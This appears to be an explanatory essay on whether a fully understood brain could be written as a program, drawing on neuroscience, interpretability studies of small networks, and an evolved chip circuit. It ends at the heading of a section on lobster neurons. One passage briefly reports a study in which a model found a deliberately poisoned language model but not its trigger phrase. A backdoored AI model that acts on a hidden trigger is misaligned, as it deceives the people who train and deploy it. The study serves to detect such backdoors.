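# Could a fully understood human brain be programmed directly, and would improving it require knowing evolution's tricks?

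## The argument and the terms it depends on

Natural selection produced the human brain, and nobody can yet fully explain how the brain gives rise to intelligence. According to one argument, if neuroscience explained the brain completely, engineers could write its intelligence as a computer program, without growing, evolving or copying a brain. Critics reply that the brain is full of evolutionary tricks, features that natural selection kept because they help, though nobody yet understands how they work or what they are for. They add that improving such a program would require knowing how evolution would have refined it.

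Top-down design means programming a system directly from a statement of what it must do and how. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) counts it as one of several routes to human-level artificial intelligence, along with machine learning, artificial evolution and neuron-by-neuron brain emulation. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the route that succeeded, and today's leading AI systems came from machine learning. The argument is about what a full understanding of the brain would make possible, so this history does not refute it.

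### Two separate claims

The building claim is that a complete understanding of the brain would let engineers program its intelligence directly. It follows from four premises:

1. The brain's intelligence results from physical processes.
2. Those processes carry out some algorithm, a definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs step by step.
3. A complete understanding of the brain would include that algorithm.
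4. Engineers can program any algorithm they know.

Few scientists dispute that intelligence has a physical basis. Chalmers argues that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. Anyone who denies this must hold that something nonphysical intervenes in the brain and changes behaviour. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

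The premise about an algorithm is more disputed. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies to both that engineers could build machines that exploit the same processes. This reply defends artificial intelligence against Penrose but not the building claim, because a device that depends on special quantum hardware is more than a program. Dreyfus's objection is less of a threat to the building claim, since ordinary computers run neural networks that contain no symbolic rules. The neuroscientist Romain Brette raises a current challenge in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts*, an interview with Middlebrooks (2026), where he argues that coding, representation, computation and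 prediction are not enough to explain cognition.

The building claim requires a procedure that people can write down. A defender can argue that the brain has an algorithm in a weaker sense if a computer can simulate its physics closely enough, because the steps of the simulation are an algorithm. But simulating every molecule would not explain how a person plans a journey, and physics alone does not guarantee that the brain has a procedure of manageable length.

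The last premise looks sound, but an adult brain learned much of what it can do. If the algorithm behind human intelligence is mainly a way of learning, engineers could design that algorithm from the top down and write it by hand, but the machine would still have to get its knowledge from experience.

The improvement claim is that making such a program better than the brain would require knowing how evolution would have refined it. This claim can be false even if the building claim is true. Engineers who had written out the brain's algorithm might notice a weakness and fix it, as programmers do with other software, without knowing what evolution would have done. Chalmers expects something like this because almost every program ever written has left room for improvement. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because programmers generally knew what each part of those programs was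 for.

The improvement claim can also be true while the building claim is false. Suppose nobody ever works out how the brain works, and engineers can only copy it. Chalmers notes that past a certain point, copying brains more accurately does not make the copies more intelligent. Engineers who wanted to alter a copy might then have little to guide them except the record of which changes natural selection had kept.

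Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that evolution is the right guide. Natural selection builds a complex feature only if each step brings an immediate advantage. A human designer can change several parts together and plan for a later benefit, so the designer's best next step may be one that evolution could never have taken. Still, anyone who proposes an improvement has to explain why people have not already evolved it if it is useful.

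### What "complete understanding" could mean

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain any machine that processes information. The top level, here called function, is what the machine does and why. His example was a supermarket cash register, which adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect a bill to meet four conditions that together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting the goods into two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price.

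The next level is the algorithm, the steps by which the machine reaches the total. Most registers work on decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. A binary machine would reach the same result by different steps. The bottom level is the mechanism, the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears in an old register or transistors in a newer one. A child who adds with pencil and paper may use the same algorithm as the register but a different mechanism.

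Marr thought the same held for nervous tissue. He compared a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed does roughly what the formula describes, and a silicon chip that does the same filtering. All three are alike at the level of function. The levels constrain one another somewhat, since an algorithm may suit some hardware better than others, but the function depends mostly on the problem and hardly at all on the material.

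With these levels in hand, one can see that "complete understanding" has at least three senses.

| Sense | For a cash register | For a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Parts list | A diagram of every component and wire | A connectome (a map of all the neurons and their connections) and a description of each cell |
| Predictive model | A simulation that gives the right total for any basket, though its owner has no idea that it adds | A simulation that responds as the brain would |
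| Explanation | "It adds the prices, digit by digit, because addition is what a fair bill requires" | A statement of what the brain computes, why, and by which steps |

The premises that intelligence is physical and that it follows an algorithm are about the brain, and their truth doesn't depend on what anyone understands. The premise that complete understanding would include the algorithm depends on what "understanding" means. If it means a parts list, the premise is false. *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory for Understanding*, a Columbia University lecture slide, states that someone who knew every molecule in the brain and could record every cell would still not know how it processes information. A predictive model contains an algorithm in a weak sense, and engineers could run it, but they would be running a copy. Only an explanation provides an algorithm that a programmer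 can write down from knowledge, which the last premise also assumes.

Marr had met the difference in his own work. In 1969 he proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, serves as a memory for motor skills, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He later admitted that the theory, even if correct, did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He came to treat the ability to write the program as a sign of real understanding. By that standard the building claim is true almost by definition, so it is not very informative. It is still unclear whether people can explain the brain at all by reverse engineering, that is, by working out its function and algorithm from its parts and behaviour.

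Improving a brain also requires foreseeing what a changed version would do. An explanation of the brain would help with that, and a predictive model would at least let people try changes and watch the results.

### Why evolved systems may resist explanation

A thing is easier to reverse engineer if somebody designed it. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) argued that natural selection works like a tinkerer, who makes a workable object out of whatever is available, rather than like an engineer, who starts with a plan and uses materials and tools made for the job. On the account Jacob follows, lungs began as pouches in the gullet of fish that swallowed air in stagnant water. Wings came from legs, and part of the ear came from a piece of jaw.

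Reuse of this kind makes it hard to say what a part is for. In blood clotting, about ten proteins cut one another in sequence, and the fragments switch later steps on or off. Some fragments also act in inflammation, immune defence or unrelated processes. Jacob concluded that biologists can rarely predict or even guess at such molecules, and must find them one at a time. His last example was the human brain, where evolution added a large neocortex (the folded outer sheet) to older structures that govern emotion. He likened this to putting a jet engine on an old horse cart. Neuroscientists have since largely abandoned the layered picture of the brain that Jacob borrowed, but the general point about reuse does not depend on it.

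Another of Jacob's examples supports explanation, because it shows that a function can be easy to state even when its history is messy. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates. This difference in mechanism is a historical accident, but both eyes use a lens to form an image, and the same optics explains why that works.

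### Hanson: copying without understanding

The economist Robin Hanson thinks engineers could reproduce a human brain on a computer without being able to explain how it works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the brain to old software that someone wants to run on a new computer. They could work out what the program does and write a new one, or they could port it, which requires knowing the language it was written in but not understanding the program itself. Brain emulation takes the second approach by running a model copied from a brain's parts and connections. Hanson told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that this would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. The copy would also inherit human desires from what Hanson calls the "spaghetti code" of evolution.

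The writer Tim Lee objected that emulation works for computers only because people designed them. A computer's specification shows which details matter and which a copy can ignore. Because the brain has no specification, a modeller has to guess, and small errors may grow as they do in weather forecasts. Hanson's *Signal Mappers Decouple* replies that the brain, unlike the weather, is a signal processor. Anything that processes signals reliably has to shield them from most of the other physical processes inside it, so a model needs only the signals and the rules that connect them. Hanson cites as evidence that brains keep working after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs, and that 200,000 people had artificial ears at the time.

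The reply is good but incomplete, because robustness shows that many physical details do not matter without identifying the ones that do. After an animal tastes something new, for instance, some neurons in its insular cortex undergo chemical changes that last for hours, which seem to let it connect the food with later sickness. A researcher who modelled those cells from a few seconds of recording would miss these changes. The artificial ear is also an awkward example for Hanson, because its designers knew what an ear is for and built a device to do that job, rather than copying an ear cell by cell.

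### Byrnes: rewriting from the purpose

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, takes nearly the opposite view. Byrnes expects many of the brain's mechanisms to stay obscure in practice, but thinks this hardly matters. If a circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. For example, a very complex circuit may only keep a rhythm, which a programmer can produce in one line of code.

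Animals survive by exploiting regular features of their surroundings, so a useful circuit must exploit some such feature, and we can describe what the circuit does by describing that feature. Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict its inputs and to choose actions that bring reward. Any trick found there could serve only a few purposes, since it would have to improve the neocortex's predictions, models or searches. People learn algebra and chess, which no distant ancestor needed. This lends the view some support, because the machinery behind those skills can hardly be a set of responses to situations our ancestors faced.

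Byrnes makes an exception for instincts, which he places in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Selection could keep a reaction that helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, for the small net gain, and that reaction would have no simple purpose to discover. This exception is large because innate drives help determine what the rest of the brain learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes an evolved system of intermediate rewards, for play, exploration and social bonding among other things, that steers learning from early in life. Byrnes thinks it is feasible to explain how a nervous system produces a known set of abilities, but not to list every way in which it serves survival and reproduction. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than the full design of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons.

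The argument's weak point is the step from "useful" to "easy to state". The arithmetic of 500 against 499 could apply anywhere in the brain, and the only reason to exempt the neocortex is the assumption that it is uniform and general. Yudkowsky, who holds that intelligence depends on a complex set of principles, quotes Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as saying that evolution has no special tendency to build on simple and general principles. A part may also be useful only because of what other parts do, as the heart is useful because the other organs need oxygen. Stating its purpose would then require explaining those other parts first.

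A programmer could also mistake the purpose of a brain region. Yudkowsky's example is a region of the visual cortex that seems to exist for recognising faces. Evidence from brain damage suggested that it also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. A programmer who replaced it with a good face recogniser would preserve its obvious function but lose this more general ability. Yudkowsky accepts that human designers will tidy up what evolution made, but thinks they should do it with some anxiety about what they are leaving out.

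An explanation can exist long before anyone finds it. Byrnes himself cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory, as a clear pattern that probably had an explanation, though 150 years of work had not produced one. He calls his belief that people already vaguely understand the neocortex a "gut feeling" and concedes that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

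General reasoning does not take either claim much further than this. Particular systems offer a better test, and the same four questions apply to each of them:

1. What did people know about the system?
2. Could anyone say what it does and why?
3. Could anyone rebuild it from that statement?
4. What did it take to improve it?

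## A microprocessor and a trained neural network with every part visible

Nobody has complete data on a human brain, so researchers can't check directly whether such data would explain how it works. They have run this check on two kinds of artificial system in which every part is visible: a microprocessor that engineers designed in the 1970s, and small neural networks that learned to do arithmetic by a method nobody chose.

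### A chip studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors that act as switches. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether these methods would lead to this description.

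A team called Visual6502 had already stripped the casing from several chips with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced how all 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation reproduces the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded its activity while each one started up. They began with a complete parts list and a nearly perfect predictive model, but pretended not to know how the chip worked.

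They first ran an algorithm for finding cell types in brain tissue on the chip's wiring map. It sorted some of the transistors into groups by their connections. One group holds values between ticks of the chip's clock, others mostly invert signals, and another controls traffic to the registers. These patterns are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

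Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time by jamming each in the "on" position, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. Each of those 186 helps with some simple operation, such as addition, that one game needs while starting up. No transistor on the chip specialises in a game, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. The chip reads the rules of Donkey Kong from the game's own memory, which is separate from the chip.

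Researchers also describe neurons by their tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some feature of the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared the rate with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they showed has any direct connection with it. The curves probably arose because both the chip's work and the screen's colours change between stages of a game.

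Correlations between transistors were also misleading. In a sample of 64, most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently badly mispredicted how often many of them switch together. Neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination, and neuroscientists often treat it as a clue to how the cells interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions between identical switches.

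Jonas and Kording next averaged the switching within each region of the chip, which gives a signal like the one an electrode picks up from brain tissue. As in brain recordings, the averages showed rhythms that differed between regions. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which collects the results of arithmetic. During Pitfall, they found no influence in the opposite direction, although the accumulator does affect the registers.

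The last analysis applied dimension reduction to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method looks for a few underlying signals that together account for most of the activity. Jonas and Kording extracted six and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. This was the most successful analysis, since all three matches are correct. Someone could learn from it that the chip has a clock and uses memory, but not that it executes instructions.

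### How far the comparison holds

The study divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas gave an early presentation of the work, some listeners told him they'd had the same idea years before, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that the brain has spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and that it can respond differently to the same situation. A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, whereas evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. One chip can run any number of programs without being rebuilt, but learning physically changes the connections in a brain, so the brain's software and hardware are the same thing.

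Most of these differences make the brain harder to study. The chip has one kind of part, behaves the same way every time and lets an experimenter change anything. If a method fails under those conditions, anyone using it on a brain needs a reason to expect it to work there. Sejnowski's point about software is stronger, because no study of the chip alone could have revealed the rules of Donkey Kong, while a sufficiently detailed map of a brain would include what its owner had learned. But the methods also missed the adders and the cycle of fetching and executing instructions, which are in the hardware.

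In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that Jonas and Kording left out a powerful method, the direct stimulation of small groups of parts. Someone who varied the voltage on a single transistor would quickly learn how it works. Doing the same to a handful of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and then the adders. With the wiring map, the experimenter could assemble these pieces into a full description.

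This is convincing for the chip. In a brain, however, the experimenter would have to know which neurons to group together, and Benster accepts that nobody knows whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules. He also describes how Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. When they destroyed cells in an area that seemed important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

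Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". Damaging transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation instead of starting a game. Better theories would also have helped, since anyone who suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

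The result is evidence against the idea that routine analysis of a parts list, or even of a working simulation, will produce an explanation. It is not evidence against the building claim where an explanation exists. Programmers have written software that plays old Atari games on modern computers by carrying out the chip's instructions, without simulating its transistors. Improvement is also straightforward here, because an engineer who knows that a circuit adds can replace it with a faster adder.

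### A network that adds by rotating

The chip's designers knew how it worked before it existed. A neural network is more like a brain in that nobody specifies the method it uses. Training adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, until it performs well. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out one small network's method in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

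The network learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number as the hours do on a clock. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised them and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, so it must have acquired a general method.

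The method treats addition as rotation. A 12-hour clock shows how it works, using the sum 10 + 3 = 1:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** An hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which here are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. **Combine the angles.** Two rules of trigonometry give the cosine and sine of a sum from those of its parts:
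   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°. The angles actually add up to 390°, which points the same way as 30°.
3. **Score every possible answer.** The score for an answer at angle C is cos(A + B − C), which peaks at 1 when C points the same way as A + B. One o'clock scores 1, two o'clock scores 0.87, and seven o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.
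4. **Repeat on other circles and add the scores.** On one circle, the right answer beats its neighbours by only 0.13. With 113 numbers evenly spaced round the dial in order, the gap would be less than 0.002. Other circles space the numbers differently, so that neighbours on one are far apart on another.

To see why the last step helps, suppose the clock had a second hand-like pointer that moved 150° for every hour. The scores would be:

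| Possible answer | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 1 higher than the next-highest answers, instead of 0.13 higher. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five circles. On each circle, the number n is at an angle of 360° × k × n / 113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. For inputs a and b, the network's score for a possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum, over the five values of k, of cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113).

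This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores, one for each combination of input pair and possible answer. Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by altering the network. Simple formulas using a single value of k closely described 433 of its 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activity with the formulas raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

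That reduction is a small counterexample to the general form of the improvement claim. People who knew a trained network's algorithm improved the network without knowing how further training would have refined it. The practical gain was negligible, though, because nearly all the network's answers were already right.

### One task, several algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn modular addition in a different way. They call the rotation method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the two numbers being added on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the halfway points for 1 and 3 and for 12 and 4 both lie towards 2. The halfway point for 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line from 2 to 8 stands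 for the answer 4.

The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because the halfway point is then the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. A network can compensate by using several circles. In one Pizza network, a single circle was right 32.8% of the time, and three circles together were right 91.4% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues examined this network's circles one at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Small changes in a network's design can determine which method it learns. For example, only the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

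Knowing what a system does is therefore not enough to tell which algorithm it uses. How much the two algorithms differ depends on the level of detail at which they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

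Modular multiplication was harder to explain. Networks learned it readily, but their weights seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent mess came from the mathematical tool used to analyse the weights. The network uses discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition by writing numbers as powers of a common base. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 3 is 3¹, so their product is 3³, which is 6. Researchers could already see every weight, but the pattern became clear only when they used an analysis suited to multiplication. Similarly, someone who already knows what an adder is can easily recognise one in the microprocessor.

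A programmer who needs modular addition can write it in one line, `(a + b) % 113`, without circles, cosines or training. This supports Byrnes's view that people can rewrite a useful circuit from its purpose and ignore its mechanism. But this is an easy case, because the researchers chose the task and so already knew the function. For much of the brain, researchers would also have to discover the function.

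### Reading programs out of trained networks

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one tiny network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues automated much of this work for other small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). Their method translates a network into an equivalent program, then removes the parts the program doesn't need. One network had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. Its program was 16,201,616 lines long, and the method cut it to three. Those lines calculate how often each letter occurs and give the most common one the highest score. The program for a smaller network that did the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

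Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. When a network had learned a method that also worked on longer inputs than it had seen in training, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow exact rules). They failed on all six tasks and languages where the networks' abilities did not extend to longer inputs.

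A short program may not exist in those six cases, because a network can perform well on familiar inputs by using a collection of special-case rules, much as Byrnes expects instincts to work. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data is so varied, although parts of the model might.

### What researchers can explain in language models

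A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which draws on grammar, facts, reasoning and much else. To make such models easier to explain, OpenAI researchers trained some with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections (*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025). They could then explain exactly how one model closes a quoted string in Python code. It records whether the string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, carries that information forward and produces the matching mark. The few connections involved can do this task on their own, and the model fails at it without them.

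Other abilities were harder to explain. The researchers only partly worked out how a model keeps track of a variable's type, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained. The technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for many single weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary dense ones. Sparse models are inefficient to train and far smaller than the leading systems. They show that engineers can build more readable networks, but not how to read existing ones.

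*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits an existing model's weights into components and runs only those that matter for a given input. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text, and the reduced versions had losses between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers sampled the components. These figures measure how much of the model's behaviour the components reproduce, but someone still has to explain what each component does.

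Losses can also make a gap look smaller than it is. A stricter measure is how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss. Researchers rarely report this figure, which makes it hard to compare methods.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, is more optimistic about ordinary networks. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread such cases, and that this neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that ordinary improvements to the design raise the share to 99–100%. His working hypothesis is that most neurons are also interpretable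 in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that short descriptions can capture what neurons in language models do and help predict when they fire.

Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as understanding. Accurate labels for every neuron would give researchers a much better parts list than neuroscience has, but would not explain how the parts work together.

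Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, now concentrates on uses such as detecting and investigating misbehaviour. Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs such tools now, so the change doesn't prove that full explanation is impossible.

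### Has anyone rewritten a large capability by hand?

No one appears to have extracted a large capability, such as fluent writing or general object recognition, from a trained network and rewritten it as an ordinary program. The successful extractions cover small tasks such as sorting, copying, counting and closing quotations, all of which programmers could already write code for.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra did this in a single reply, without training the network or running any code. Two AI models then independently translated the weights into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The network predicts where the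 ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks.

The translation worked so well because the network was a program to begin with. Astra had devised a strategy and encoded it in a few per cent of the available weights. When Goworek and colleagues showed it networks that had learned new games through ordinary training, Astra mostly recovered where objects appear on the board but not how the games work. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but misidentified the action that hits a mole. In all ten attempts, it also picked out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour.

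Goworek and colleagues then gave Astra a task with no obvious program, recognising handwritten digits. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and other features from its general knowledge of what digits look like, without seeing the images. Its networks were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%, and training a network of the same size gave 97%. People can describe this task in a sentence and inspect every weight in a network that does it well, but they haven't yet been able to turn either into written rules that work as well as the trained network.

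## An evolved chip circuit and the lobster's stomach circuit

A system can have a simple function and still be very hard to explain. One example is an electronic circuit that artificial evolution produced in the 1990s to tell two tones apart. Another is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach of a lobster or crab. Researchers knew from the start what both do and could examine their parts one at a time, but nobody has fully explained either.

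### A circuit that nobody designed

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a computer evolve a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the chip, a field-programmable gate array, which is a grid of identical cells that software can rewire at any time. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and can perform any logical operation on two signals. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and where its inputs came from.

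The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks in each cycle of the tone, but Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure intervals tens or hundreds of thousands of times longer than the delay through any of its parts. Many people thought this was impossible.

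The computer searched for a circuit as follows:

1. It generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it chose parents by rank, usually spliced two of them together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.
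4. It repeated the scoring and breeding for 5,000 generations.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it separated the tones, apart from some rapid flickering, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. Earlier attempts failed because they scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, which left selection no small improvements to build on.

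### What was odd about the winner

To find out which of the 100 cells the final circuit needed, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether performance dropped. The circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding the output of one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

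The circuit worked over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during the run. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the boundary between "high" and "low" tones shifted and the output began to flicker. Loading the same bits into a different part of the chip cut the score by about 7%. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Human engineers avoid this kind of behaviour by dividing a job into modules, limiting how the modules can affect one another, and usually adding a clock so that every gate has time to settle at "on" or "off". Thompson points out that without such rules, a designer would have to consider the detailed physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Selection depended only on the score, so the evolved circuit could use any behaviour of the chip. Its cells are groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously,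 and in the circuit's ancestors these voltages varied in ways that digital designers try to prevent.

### How much the later analysis explained

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to work out how the circuit measured time. They drew the 32 cells as an ordinary logic diagram and found that it had three parts. While the input is high, the feedback loops in two of the parts lock into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second, and the third part holds the output steady. The input stays high for 500 millionths of a second in each cycle of the low tone and 50 millionths in each cycle of the high one. Within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the circuit settles on the correct output. It must therefore keep some trace of how long the input was high, although none of its cells switches during that time once the loops have locked.

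Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They built a detector on the chip to catch very brief signals circulating in the loops, and it caught none. They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and built a copy from separate small chips, but neither ever worked.

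Thompson and Layzell learned more from the circuit's ancestors. In the first one that responded to pitch, the output oscillated after each pulse at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. One part of the final circuit still does something similar, and the other two parts turn the oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to simulate it. They also found that the unconnected cells lie along the route these signals take and apparently adjust the signals' delays. They never found out where the chip stores the length of the pulse. Their best guess was that an unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or drains while the input is high.

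The hidden timer is the clearest example of an evolutionary trick, though here the selection was artificial. Its purpose is obvious and every bit of the circuit's configuration is recorded, but nobody knows how it works. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes guessed that a good physicist could find the circuit's main features, but that some details might have no better explanation than a simulation. The actual simulation failed because it left out the physical effect that mattered.

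Thompson and Layzell's copy had the right gates and connections but did not work, which counts against Hanson's view that a copy needs only the signals and the rules that connect them. A brain probably depends less on the peculiarities of its hardware and surroundings than Thompson's circuit, which evolved on one chip in one room. Natural selection acts on a design across many bodies and conditions, and a trick that worked in only one of them would not spread. Thompson proposed to imitate this by scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures.

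Engineers can build a tone detector from a clock and a counter. That design would work on any chip of this type, though Thompson expected it to take up much more silicon. After moving the evolved circuit to the new part of the chip, Thompson restored its perfect performance by running the search for another 100 generations. He didn't need to know how the timer worked or predict how evolution would change it. The partial explanation did help Thompson and Layzell judge whether the circuit would go wrong after months of use. They could say this was very unlikely because almost everything in the circuit resets whenever the input goes high.

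### Thirty neurons that run a stomach

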